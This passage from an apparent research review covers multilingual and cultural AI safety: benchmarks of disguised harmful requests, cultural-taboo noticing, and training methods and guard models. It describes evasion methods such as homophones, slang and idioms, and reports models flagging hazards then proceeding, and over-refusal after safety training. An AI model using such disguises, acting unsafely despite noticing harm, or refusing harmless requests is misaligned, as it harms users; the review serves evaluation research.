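The type of adaptation may explain why the results differ. Choi and colleagues rebuilt requests with local news and legal material, while the ROK-FORTRESS translators replaced references and kept the rest of the scenario. Neuwinger and colleagues also mainly replaced references, and their results are closer to those of ROK-FORTRESS. TukaBench rewrote requests more extensively, and its results are closer to those of Choi and colleagues.

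This explanation is tentative because the studies also differ in their models, types of harm and scoring. Lee and colleagues point to several of these differences, and regard their results as complementary to earlier work that used the same adaptation method as Choi and colleagues. Running both kinds of adaptation on the same plain requests and models would settle much of the question.

### Wordplay and slang in Chinese

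Chinese internet users have many ways to avoid writing a sensitive word. *Beyond English and Evasion* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao, 2026) presents 1,897 Chinese requests that use these methods. A native speaker wrote them all by hand, and a second researcher reviewed the labels.

Some methods disguise the written word, for example with a homophone, a similar-looking character, Roman letters or the separate parts of a character. Others use slang that outsiders don't understand, or soften a request by presenting it as curiosity or research. Slang is the closest to the squid idiom because the reader has to know what the phrase means, whereas with a homophone the reader only has to recover an ordinary word.

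Some disguised requests are harmless. In one example, a user describes punching a pillow to relieve stress and writes part of the word "pillow" in Roman letters. The right response is to answer. The table shows how the researchers labelled the 1,544 requests they have finished annotating.

| Subject | Refuse | Redirect | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and violence | 40 | 31 | 76 |
| Drugs and illicit trade | 501 | 0 | 0 |
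| Fraud | 303 | 159 | 37 |
| Satire | 0 | 397 | 0 |

"Redirect" means responding to a person's distress and pointing them to support, or responding to satire without treating it as fact. Because refusal is the correct response to every drug request, a model could get a perfect score on that subject by refusing anything that resembles drug slang. Testing harmless requests that use the same slang would show whether a model does this.

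Zaghouani and colleagues write that safety systems that work in English fail in Chinese, but they have not yet tested any models on the benchmark, so it provides no evidence about how often models refuse these requests. They also can't report how well independent annotators would agree, because the second researcher checked the existing labels instead of assigning new ones.

*CSSBench* (2026), which tests small models on harmful requests disguised in ways specific to Chinese, argues that existing Chinese benchmarks may overestimate safety because they mostly use undisguised requests. According to *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), researchers know little about how well automated judges handle the same disguises.

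### Testing language and culture separately and together

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* in July 2026. The brief recommends testing language and culture both separately and together, because a model may behave safely in a language test but fail when the same exchange relies on local idioms, institutions or norms.

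The results above support this advice. Testing ROK-FORTRESS's tuned requests only in Korean would not reveal whether the language or the setting lowered the risk score. Testing language and setting separately isn't enough either, because their combined effect isn't always the sum of the two, as K-EXAONE's results and the TukaBench averages show.

The Forum also recommends checking automated judges in each language. It cites a joint test by several governments in which such judges differed from human experts most in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has plenty of training text, so having plenty doesn't guarantee that automated judges will be reliable in a language.

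The Forum's category of cultural weaknesses groups idioms and shared stories with institutions and regional norms. A test of indirection has to separate them, because a model could know Korean labour law and still misread a Korean idiom. Writing a plain and an idiomatic version of each of ROK-FORTRESS's four combinations would produce eight versions of every request, or 5,360 for the 670 requests with local references. Native speakers would probably have to write the idiomatic ones, since models often invent expressions that nobody uses.

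## Do models notice a culturally specific problem that nobody names?

Models often miss a culturally specific problem that nobody names. In the main test so far, ten leading models recognised 83% of cultural mistakes when a user asked about them in a sentence or two, but only 50% when the same mistakes were a detail in a larger task. This is relevant to the middle step of a refusal, in which the model recognises harm in a request it has understood. However, most of the mistakes were breaches of etiquette or local law, so the figures can't be applied directly to disguised harmful requests.

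### Chrysanthemums for the host

Suppose someone in France asks a model to plan a dinner visit, including a timetable and a budget, and says they will bring the host chrysanthemums as a thank-you. In France these flowers signify death, so a good answer would suggest others. But the user hasn't asked whether the flowers are suitable, and a model could plan the whole evening without mentioning the problem.

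*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has 100 scenarios of this kind for each of ten countries, written in the country's main language. Each country's set covers 20 local norms, with five scenarios for each. One Turkish norm is that throwing away bread is disrespectful, and a South Korean one is that people don't write names in red ink.

The benchmark also has 450 harmful requests per country, which brings the total to 5,500 test cases. They concern local forms of crime, self-harm, hatred, class conflict and political misinformation. One example is fraud involving *jeonse*, the large deposit that many South Korean tenants pay in place of monthly rent. The researchers disguised the requests and kept only versions that had succeeded against one of three other models, so the harmful-answer rates don't apply to ordinary requests. All three models came from OpenAI or Google, which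 may have raised the rates for the two companies' newer models.

AI models proposed the norms and wrote the scenarios, and two native speakers from each country, who had lived there for at least 15 years, chose which to keep. The reviewers agreed more than 92% of the time on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scenario sounded natural, but only moderately on how offensive a breach would be. One weakness is that Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the scenarios, and Gemini 3 Flash, which screened them, were also among the models tested.

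### Knowing a taboo and noticing it

Choi and colleagues compared the scenarios with 200 short questions, one for each norm. These questions don't name the taboo either, but they ask directly about the act, for example whether chrysanthemums would be a nice thank-you present.

The table shows how often each model pointed out the problem. The fourth column divides the third by the second to estimate how often a model noticed a problem it knew about. This assumes that a model never noticed a problem in a scenario if it would have missed the same problem in a short question. The last column gives the harmful-answer rate on the disguised requests.

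| Model | Short question | Larger task | Noticed, if known | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.5% | 76.1% | 82% | 43.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.9% | 72.7% | 83% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 68.2% | 75% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.9% | 64.4% | 76% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.0% | 63.6% | 68% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 87.9% | 60.4% | 69% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.3% | 42.8% | 52% | 59.2% |
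| Grok 4.20 | 83.9% | 25.4% | 30% | 30.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 69.8% | 13.8% | 20% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.8% | 11.5% | 20% | 92.0% |
| Average | 83.2% | 49.9% | 60% | 44.8% |

All ten models did worse on the larger tasks. If the format made no difference, all ten would move in the same direction only about one time in 500. The models also differed much more in how often they noticed cultural problems than in how much they knew about them. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 did about equally well on the short questions, but GPT-5.4 pointed out two and a half times as many problems in the scenarios. A test of cultural knowledge would not have shown this difference. The strongest of these models now have successors that may do better.

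The drop can't be attributed to inattention alone, because the scenarios are also longer than the questions and set a different task. The score also counts only what a model mentions, so a model that noticed the chrysanthemums but left them out as trivial would be scored as having missed them.

*SEAM* (2026) made a cleaner comparison, though not a cultural one. It tested AI agents that operate a computer on tasks where recognizing the hazard required combining information from several screens. When the researchers kept the screens the same but added one sentence describing the hazard to the user's instruction, every general-purpose model took the harmful action in at most 22% of cases. These models evidently had the safety knowledge but often failed to combine the information without the added sentence. The sentence had little effect on two models built specifically for computer use, which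 still took the harmful action 72% and 51% of the time.

The scores in *XL-SafetyBench* also depend on GPT-5.2, which judged the answers. It agreed with native speakers on 87.6% of 350 answers to cultural scenarios and 82.9% of 700 answers to harmful requests. Cohen's kappa was 0.75 and 0.66 respectively, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These checks covered seven of the ten countries, leaving out France, Indonesia and Türkiye. When Choi and colleagues flipped labels at random to imitate the judge's errors, the ranking of the models barely changed, but this doesn't rule out systematic errors. The judge apparently had to identify the hidden problem without help, so it could have missed the same obscure taboos as the models.

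### Which problems models miss

Models noticed the unnamed problem most in scenarios set in the United States and least in those set in India and Türkiye. The table gives averages over the ten models. The last column shows their scores on a general-knowledge test that used the same questions in every language.

| Country and language | Problems noticed | Harmful answers | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
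| United States, English | 69.5% | 34.5% | 89.2% |
| South Korea, Korean | 59.8% | 52.8% | 84.4% |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 52.9% | 38.7% | 85.3% |
| Germany, German | 51.6% | 43.9% | 86.2% |
| Japan, Japanese | 51.5% | 47.9% | 85.8% |
| Spain, Spanish | 47.2% | 48.3% | 87.7% |
| France, French | 46.1% | 43.6% | 86.0% |
| United Arab Emirates, Arabic | 44.1% | 57.0% | 84.7% |
| Türkiye, Turkish | 38.5% | 39.1% | 84.5% |
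| India, Hindi | 37.7% | 42.2% | 84.9% |

The study pairs each country with one language and its own set of norms. The low score for India could therefore reflect the models' ability in Hindi, their knowledge of Indian customs, or the choice of unusually obscure customs. Choi and colleagues say their design can't separate country from language, and suggest comparing countries that share a language, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina.

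Some of their other results make language a less likely explanation. The models had their lowest general-knowledge score in Korean but noticed more in the Korean scenarios than in any others except the American ones. The researchers also gave the models seven countries' scenarios in English, and the average stayed at 47.5%. Scores rose by one to four percentage points for Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan, and fell by one to six for Spain, France and Germany. Choi and colleagues suggest the reason is that much of the detailed writing about non-European societies is in English, which is plausible, though seven countries are too few to be confident. These shifts are small compared with the 32-point gap between the United States and India.

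Models may also know less about some societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that models substantially underestimate how much everyday norms differ between societies, and that asking in the local language improved their accuracy only modestly.

All ten models did worst on problems involving symbols and gifts, noticing 31.5% of them on average. For food, mourning, public conduct, hierarchy and law, the averages ranged from 51% to 56%. Choi and colleagues suggest that laws and forms of address are easier because people write them down.

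Symbols and gifts are also the closest of the six categories to indirection. They include unlucky numbers, the meanings of colours and superstitions about words that sound alike. In Japanese, for instance, one word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". A model has to connect the two words to see a problem with a gift of four cups, much as it has to connect squid with dismissal. Choi and colleagues don't break down the short questions by category, so it isn't clear whether models don't know these associations or know them but don't apply them.

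### Why refusing and noticing need separate scores

Across all ten models, those with lower harmful-answer rates tended to notice a larger share of the cultural problems (correlation −0.74). When Choi and colleagues kept only the seven closed models, which their developers don't release for others to run, the correlation shrank to −0.27 and was no longer statistically significant. A single score may therefore not be enough to measure both how well a model refuses harmful requests and how well it notices cultural problems.

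Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 account for most of the original correlation because they did very badly on both measures. Leaving out just those two also gives −0.27. But seven models are too few to show that the two abilities are unrelated. With seven, a measured correlation of −0.27 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.6. Without Grok, the correlation among the other six closed models is −0.57.

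The individual results are better evidence for scoring noticing and harmful answers separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed the most cultural problems but gave harmful answers to 43% of the disguised requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed somewhat fewer problems and gave harmful answers to under 3% of the requests. Grok gave fewer harmful answers than Gemini but noticed only a third as many problems. The same mismatch appears between countries. South Korea ranked second-highest for both the share of problems noticed and the rate of harmful answers.

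### Safe because it didn't understand

Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models that developers had built for a particular country or language, three for each country except the United States. They tested each model only on its own country's cases. Most pointed out fewer than 15% of the cultural problems, and several pointed out none, although training on a lot of text in the local language might be expected to help. The best was South Korea's EXAONE 236B, which pointed out 30%. GPT-5.4 pointed out 75% on the same Korean scenarios.

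Some of them still looked very safe on the harmful requests. CroissantLLM, a small French-English model, gave harmful answers to only 8%, but 63% of its replies were irrelevant or incoherent and just 29% were refusals. Choi and colleagues call this "comprehension-masked safety". The invented weak model from earlier looked safe for the same reason.

The table below covers the seven local models with harmful-answer rates below 35%, and EXAONE.

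| Model | Country | Harmful answers | Non-engagement | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | France | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% |
| Teuken 7B | Germany | 17.6% | 54.4% | 28.0% |
| Kumru 2B | Türkiye | 17.6% | 44.7% | 37.7% |
| Param2 17B | India | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% |
| SOLAR 100B | South Korea | 32.0% | 33.1% | 34.9% |
| Iberian 7B | Spain | 32.9% | 27.1% | 40.0% |
| Sarvam 105B | India | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% |
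| EXAONE 236B | South Korea | 45.6% | 3.6% | 50.8% |

Param2 refused 3% of the requests and Sarvam 105B refused 64%. Param2 still gave fewer harmful answers, so a developer who looked only at that measure would pick it for Indian users.

CroissantLLM and Kumru both scored slightly below chance on a multiple-choice knowledge test in their own languages, which supports the idea that they lack comprehension. CroissantLLM's figures leave out 100 of its 450 replies, mostly because the requests were too long for it to process.

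Across the 27 models, harmful answers and non-engagement had a correlation of −0.81. This sounds like strong evidence that incomprehension masks danger, but part of it follows from arithmetic. Every reply is harmful, a refusal or non-engagement, so the three shares always add up to 100%:

$$\text{harmful} = 100\% - \text{refusals} - \text{non-engagement}$$

If every model refused 30% of requests, a model with 10% non-engagement would give 60% harmful answers, and one with 50% non-engagement would give 20%. The correlation would be −1, whatever the reason for the irrelevant replies. If the three shares were random, with every split equally likely, the correlation would be −0.5. The observed correlation is stronger than that, but the irrelevant replies themselves are better evidence. The leading models almost never failed to engage, so this problem doesn't affect their scores.

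A model can understand the language and still miss the cultural problem. A.X-K1, a very large South Korean model, scored 82% on the Korean knowledge test, about the same as GPT-5.4, but noticed only 7% of the cultural problems in the Korean scenarios. It gave harmful answers to 90% of the harmful requests, twice GPT-5.4's rate.

### Inferring a culture without using it

A model can also work out where a user is from and then fail to use that information in its answer. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests this with units of measurement, which have a clear right answer in most countries. In one conversation, a customer gives a name and phone number, then asks for the temperature on a thermometer that shows both Celsius and Fahrenheit. If the name is Antoine and the number is in the French format, the answer should be in Celsius.

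When Miao and colleagues asked models directly where the user was from, one clue raised accuracy from almost nothing to about 80%, and two made it almost perfect. The models chose the right units much less reliably, even though they were instructed to adapt the answer to the user's cultural background. People who had lived in those countries gave suitable answers 91% of the time, so the clues were clear enough.

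The gap mostly closed when models were instructed to work out the user's background before answering. Larger models benefited more. Step-by-step reasoning with no mention of culture also helped, but less. So the models had the relevant knowledge but needed a prompt to apply it to the question. The main test was in English. In a small trial with translated conversations, where the language itself indicates the country, one model still sometimes quoted prices in dollars.

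Models also fail to use what they know about taboos. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, collected 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. One depends on a Chinese idiom in which a man who "wears a green hat" has an unfaithful wife, so a green hat is an insulting present for a Chinese man but a fine one for a Saudi. The researchers tested each taboo with yes-or-no questions and with natural requests that led towards breaking it.

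GPT-4o mini showed knowledge of the taboo but still broke it in 64% to 76% of cases, depending on whether the questions were in English, Chinese or Spanish. For Qwen3 8B, the range was 49% to 63%. These figures may overstate the gap between knowledge and behavior. He and colleagues counted 95% of the taboos as known to GPT-4o mini in English, but it answered only 76% of the English yes-or-no questions correctly. There were about three questions per taboo, and they may have counted a taboo as known after one correct answer. Both models are also much weaker than today's best models.

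Models generally recognise the right behaviour more easily than they produce it. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) described everyday situations, such as a host receiving a wrapped present in Indonesia, where people usually open gifts later. Given the country and two options, three open models chose the locally documented behaviour 76% to 87% of the time. When they had to give advice in their own words, their advice matched that behaviour 58% to 75% of the time.

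When the prompt misstated a country's custom, for example by saying that Indonesians open gifts immediately, the share of the models' advice that followed the real custom fell to between 16% and 43%. Arif and colleagues then blocked two of the models from using the false statement while generating the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the share from 18% to 58%, almost exactly what it was without the false statement. The model still had the correct information, but the false statement had overridden it. An employer's false claim that a discriminatory practice is normal in their country might affect a model's answer in the same way, although the study covered only social customs.

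Telling a model to look for cultural clues doesn't always help much. In *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026), simulated patients revealed their preferences in earlier conversations and then asked for health advice. GPT-5.2 accommodated only 6.5% of the norms a patient followed. Instructions to look for cultural clues raised this to 10.3%, and stating the norms outright raised it to 22.2%. Scoring errors may explain some of the failure, because the automatic judge agreed with each of two human annotators less than two-thirds of the time. Health advice is also harder to adapt than a temperature, since an answer has to account for several preferences at once.

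### From a taboo to a disguised request

A taboo hidden in a dinner plan is in some ways a good stand-in for a disguised harmful request. The *zuo yuezi* letter is a close match, because the model must supply the custom itself to detect the problem. If models miss two in five problems even when they have the relevant knowledge, they could easily miss the one in this letter.

But a hidden taboo is incidental to the task, while the harm in a disguised request is usually what the user wants. A model can plan the dinner without thinking about the chrysanthemums, but to write the squid letter it has to work out that the employer wants to dismiss someone. Models may therefore miss harmful aims less often than they miss taboos, at least when they have to decode the aim to be of any use. However, the taboo scenarios state the sensitive detail literally, and an idiom or riddle adds a step where the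 model could go wrong.

The stakes also differ, because refusal training teaches models to look out for serious harm, not for awkward presents. A model that says nothing about red ink might still object to discrimination. But missing a danger can be serious even when the user means well. Chen, Davidson and Lake (2025), in *SAGE-Eval*, give the example of a parent who plans to pack melon balls for a ten-month-old and asks what else to include. The model should warn that the baby could choke. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) points out that a refusal would leave such a user unaware of the risk. A model could be very good at warning and helping users who make innocent mistakes, yet still write the squid letter when it should decline.

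Models sometimes notice a danger and proceed anyway. *SayDo* (2026) tested recent models in chat and as controllers of a simulated robot. In 73% of cases where a model acted unsafely, it had flagged the hazard beforehand. Where the researchers could read the model's reasoning, it often cited the user's instruction as the reason for proceeding.

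## Which training narrows the gap, and what does it cost?

Several kinds of training narrow the gap between English and other languages, and some need no refusals written in those languages. But researchers have tested them almost entirely on translated requests, so it is unclear whether any would help with the squid letter. The training can also make a model refuse harmless requests or do worse at maths, and some of these side effects differ between languages.

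The remedies differ in what developers have to supply and in what they pass on:

| Remedy | What developers supply | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | Harmful requests translated into several languages | The model's own safer answers in English |
| Weight editing | A small set of translated harmful and harmless requests | The pattern of activity that harmful English requests cause |
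| Layer swapping | English refusals, plus ordinary examples in the target language | Layers from a copy trained to refuse in English |
| Template-based training | Refusals and helpful answers in many languages | Practice at refusing requests with local details |
| Guard model | Requests and answers in many languages, labelled safe or unsafe | A separate model's judgement |

### A model that teaches itself

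In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a model's behaviour in English to train the same model in other languages. The training data could include, for example, the request for the dismissal letter in Bengali.

1. One copy of the model, the "student", sees only the Bengali request.
2. Another copy, the "teacher", sees the Bengali request, its English translation and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali.
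3. One of the two copies writes a reply, and both predict each next word of it.
4. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's, while the teacher stays fixed.

Developers then keep the student, which no longer needs the translation. Nobody has to write a refusal in any language. Qin and colleagues estimate that generating replies for rival training methods would cost between $450 and $1,200. Avoiding that cost is a small saving for a company, but the saving would grow with the number of languages.

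A few words usually commit a model to refusing, so the method gives each word a weight:

$$w_t = \underbrace{\left(1 - \frac{\text{entropy}_t}{\log 32}\right)}_{\text{teacher's confidence}} \times \underbrace{\big(1 - p_{\text{student}}(y_t^*)\big)}_{\text{student's disagreement}}$$

Here y\*_t is the teacher's most probable word at position t. The entropy is low when the teacher puts most of its probability on one of its 32 most likely words. If the teacher's confidence is 0.9, the weight is 0.81 when the student gives y\*_t a probability of 10%, and 0.09 when the student gives it 90%.

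Qin and colleagues used self-distillation to train four models on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them in those languages and six others, including Swahili and Javanese. Their failure rate counts invalid replies as well as harmful ones, so it is higher than a harmful-answer rate. On one translated test, Llama 3 8B's failure rate, averaged over the ten languages, fell from 21.2% to 2.0%. The model's score on a multilingual knowledge test did not change. The best rival method, a variant of DPO, reduced the failure rate to 6.1% but lowered the knowledge score from 48% to 23%.

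Llama's failure rate in Swahili fell from 69.5% to 4.1%, even though the training data contained no Swahili. Qwen3 8B's rate fell only from 94.9% to 63.8% when it was trained on replies written by the teacher. Most of its remaining failures were invalid replies (57.1% of all replies) rather than harmful ones (6.7%), so self-distillation evidently couldn't teach Qwen to write good Swahili.

What the teacher sees makes a large difference. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B when the student writes the replies.

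| Extra material for the teacher | Failure rate | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.2% | 48.2% |
| A ready-made refusal | 11.6% | 18.6% |
| English translation only | 7.0% | 30.3% |
| Instruction to reason in English only | 8.0% | 34.6% |
| Translation and instruction | 2.0% | 48.2% |

The model trained on a ready-made refusal scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so it may often have failed to give a usable answer. Qwen3 8B did not have this problem, but it too was safest when the teacher had both the translation and the instruction. Working out the answer in English seems to transfer better than copying a refusal.

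The method depends on good translations and on a model that is already safe in the teacher's language. The evaluation also used translated requests and did not test idioms or literary forms separately.

### Editing the weights

Weight editing achieves a similar transfer with one calculation instead of further training. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, start from the small set of neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless requests. Strengthening the English neurons made several models' answers safer in other languages. It helped less when a language shared few of these neurons with English, which is broadly consistent with earlier work on shared safety neurons.

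Liang and colleagues therefore calculate a change to the neurons' weights, ΔW, that makes harmful requests in other languages produce the English pattern:

$$\min_{\Delta W}\; \lVert X_{\text{harmful}}\,\Delta W - D\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert X_{\text{harmless}}\,\Delta W\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \Delta W\rVert^2$$

Each X contains the neurons' input activations for a set of requests, and D is the gap between the neurons' current response to the harmful requests and the English pattern. The first term closes this gap, the second preserves the response to harmless requests, and the third keeps the change small. γ and λ weight the last two terms. The method also restricts ΔW to a few independent patterns of change to avoid overfitting a small sample.

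The researchers machine-translated 313 harmful English requests into Chinese, Vietnamese, Japanese, Thai, Indonesian, Bengali and Hebrew. They compared their edit with MPO, a training method meant to make a model prefer safe replies as strongly in other languages as in English. The table shows how many of the 313 requests got a harmful answer.

| Model and language | Original | Weight edit | MPO | Both |
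|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Japanese | 79 | 34 | 50 | 30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Bengali | 110 | 65 | 91 | 58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Hebrew | 39 | 46 | 36 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Japanese | 39 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Bengali | 98 | 60 | 25 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Hebrew | 48 | 24 | 17 | 11 |

The edit did better than MPO on average in both Llama models, but MPO did better in all five Qwen models. Using both gave the lowest average in all seven models. Results in Hebrew got slightly worse in both Llama models after the edit alone, though rises of six or seven requests could easily be due to chance.

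Even after the edit, Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers to nearly a fifth of the Bengali requests. The edit takes little compute, but it is therefore more useful as an addition to training than as a replacement for it. Like other machine-translated tests, this one doesn't measure how the edit would affect idioms.

### Swapping layers

Developers who adapt a model to a new language can accidentally weaken its refusals. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) try to restore those refusals by combining two trained copies of the same model.

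One copy of the model is trained on 2,000 English safety examples, and another on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. The method then measures how much each kind of training changed each layer, as a share of that training's total changes. The combined model takes each layer from the copy with the larger share, or averages the two versions of the layer if the shares are nearly equal. A finer version makes the same choice separately for the two main parts of each layer.

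The table shows harmful-answer rates on a translated test, averaged over the four languages. Two models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3Guard, judged the same answers.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma judge | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen judge | Qwen3 8B, Gemma judge | Qwen3 8B, Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.0% | 32.6% | 41.4% | 22.2% |
| Target-language training | 53.9% | 37.8% | 51.9% | 32.3% |
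| English safety training | 24.2% | 16.0% | 41.3% | 21.6% |
| Both kinds of training mixed | 38.7% | 26.0% | 42.7% | 25.8% |
| Swapped layers | 31.4% | 18.7% | 38.1% | 21.5% |

Swapping layers undid the harm from language training and worked better than mixing the two kinds of data. But the Llama copy trained only on English safety examples gave even fewer harmful answers than the swapped Llama, as the success of English-only training in RefusEU might suggest. It scored only one or two points lower on tests of knowledge, reading and maths.

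The judges disagreed widely in Swahili, where Gemma labelled 55.9% of the original Llama's answers harmful and Qwen3Guard labelled 14.7%. Human annotators who checked 50 Swahili cases agreed with Gemma on 64% of them and with Qwen3Guard on 70%. The annotators worked from Korean translations, so some of the mismatches may be their errors rather than the judges'. Either way, the Swahili results are too unreliable to rank the methods by small differences.

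### Templates with local details

None of these methods adds local knowledge about harm. Neuwinger and colleagues try to add it with MSafeTemp, a collection for training and testing that they released in October 2026. For the training part, they expanded 2,500 harmful English requests into about 1.8 million harmful and harmless ones in 44 languages, and they held back a fifth of the original requests, with all their variants, for testing.

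The cultural detail comes from "cultural cards", which Gemma 4 31B wrote for every language except English and Zulu. Each card lists local groups, organisations, places, public figures, historical events and charged terms, with notes on each entry's social context and the roles it can suitably fill. A Gemini model checked the cards, but the researchers reviewed by hand only those for a few languages they know. There is only one card per language, so the Arabic card covers both Moroccans and Iraqis.

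After translating a template, the system searches for an entry that fits one of its blanks. An automatic check rejects entries that are out of place, such as those that would swap victim and perpetrator. Only about 28% of templates passed with a local entry, and localised requests make up about 5% of the collection.

MSafeTemp comes closest to culturally embedded indirection when it uses politically loaded local terms. In a Swiss German example about hiring discrimination, the general version concerns older people, while the local version concerns asylum seekers and mentions *Sozialtourismus* ("welfare tourism"), a term from Swiss politics. A German example uses *Passdeutsche* ("passport Germans"), a far-right insult for naturalised citizens that an outsider could take as a neutral description. Before training, Olmo 3 7B refused five general versions of the German request but answered the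 local one, which it refused after training. This is a single case, and the local version also named a real extremist movement, so the insult may not have caused the initial failure.

The cards don't list idioms, proverbs or riddles as such, and the harmful aim of the surrounding request is usually clear. MSafeTemp therefore trains models to recognise local subjects more than indirect phrasing.

### What native speakers thought

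People with experience in AI safety or content moderation rated prompts in languages they speak natively or fluently. They gave the wording an average of 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit, and they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels. They agreed with far fewer of the "harmless" labels, often because a prompt still seemed harmful despite its softened or fictional setting.

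These averages come from 15 sets of 40 ratings in 11 languages. English scored 4.99 for naturalness, while Greek scored 3.38, and 3.23 for cultural fit. Ten of the languages are European and the other is Chinese, so the ratings can't be used to judge the quality of the Amharic or Yoruba prompts. If the sample matched the full collection, few of the rated prompts had local entries, and the cultural fit score may mostly describe general prompts.

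### What the trained models gained

Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned models on refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests and general instructions, then applied DPO to pairs of the models' own replies. The table compares developers' finished models before and after both stages. The figures for harmful answers and the first figures for over-refusal come from MSafeTemp's test in 60 languages, whose source requests were not used in training. OR-Bench is a separate test of harmless requests that look harmful.

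| Model | Harmful answers | Over-refusal, MSafeTemp | Refusals, OR-Bench | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 82.6% → 34.6% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 83.2% → 38.4% | 80.2% → 72.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 52.5% → 49.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 4.6% → 24.8% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

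Neuwinger and colleagues report that 16 languages absent from the training data gained nearly as much as the others. The models seem to have learned something more general than how to refuse in particular languages, which fits the transfer seen in RefusEU.

The gains were less clear on tests that other researchers built. All four models gave fewer harmful answers on the Aya red-teaming test, but none had started above 2.1%. On a multilingual toxicity test, Olmo and Apertus 1.5 improved, while Llama worsened from 4.4% to 6.1% and the older Apertus from 4.7% to 5.8%. Some of the large improvement on MSafeTemp may therefore come from practice with its style of request.

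Every model also got worse at maths, by 7 to 16 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the quality of their general instruction data caused the drop, so better data might reduce it.

The effect on over-refusal varied by model. Both versions of Apertus refused fewer harmless requests after training, but Olmo refused far more, even though each harmful template had harmless counterparts. Llama's refusals barely changed on MSafeTemp's own harmless requests but rose by 20 points on OR-Bench. Some of those added refusals may be correct, because the researchers' judge considered about a fifth of OR-Bench's requests harmful, and the original Llama had answered most of these.

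The before-and-after figures come from training on the whole mixture, so they don't show how much the local details contributed. A study of guard models tested their contribution more directly.

### A guard model for nine languages

Developers can add a guard model, such as the Qwen3Guard monitor in Karne's experiments, without retraining the assistant. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) built a guard model for English, Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Japanese, Thai and Chinese.

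The researchers began with English examples and had a model identify the quarter or so that were tied to a particular culture. Another model adapted these for each target culture, for instance by replacing an American Social Security card with India's Aadhaar identity card. The researchers then translated the adapted English text with Google Translate. For the final version, they also translated the examples back into English and discarded any whose safety label had changed.

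The table shows average F1 scores across eight sets of results.

| Guard model | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Earlier guard trained in English | 64.2 |
| Translated data, no cultural adaptation | 81.7 |
| With cultural adaptation | 82.8 |
| With adaptation and extra adversarial examples | 83.1 |
| Final version, with stricter filtering | 84.2 |

Training in more languages produced most of the improvement, while cultural adaptation added about one point. On the researchers' own test, which includes culturally adapted examples, adaptation raised the score by only 0.7 points for requests and 0.1 for answers. The largest gains, of three and four points, came on two tests by other researchers. Adaptation may therefore have helped mainly by making the training text more varied, rather than by teaching cultural knowledge. But fewer than a fifth of the examples in the researchers' own test are culture-specific,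 so its average could hide a larger effect on those examples.

Joshi and colleagues trained guards on different numbers of languages and tested each one on requests in 17 languages. A guard trained on English and Hindi scored 79.1. Adding Arabic and Japanese raised the score to 84.3, but training on 12 languages raised it only to 85.3. These averages include the training languages, which make up a larger share of the test as more are added. Even so, the guard trained on four languages did almost as well as the one trained on 12, so most of its skill must have carried over to languages it wasn't trained on.

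The instructions for cultural adaptation mention idioms, but the model adapts the text while it is still in English. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly cover linguistic aspects of culture. The filter could even remove the most useful idioms. If a harmful Chinese sentence with the squid idiom came back from translation as a sentence about cooking, its label would change from unsafe to safe and the filter would discard it.

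### Why translations can't explain an unfamiliar idiom

Self-distillation, weight editing and layer swapping all extend something the model already does in English. They can't do this for an idiom unless the model, or someone preparing the data, connects the idiom with its meaning.

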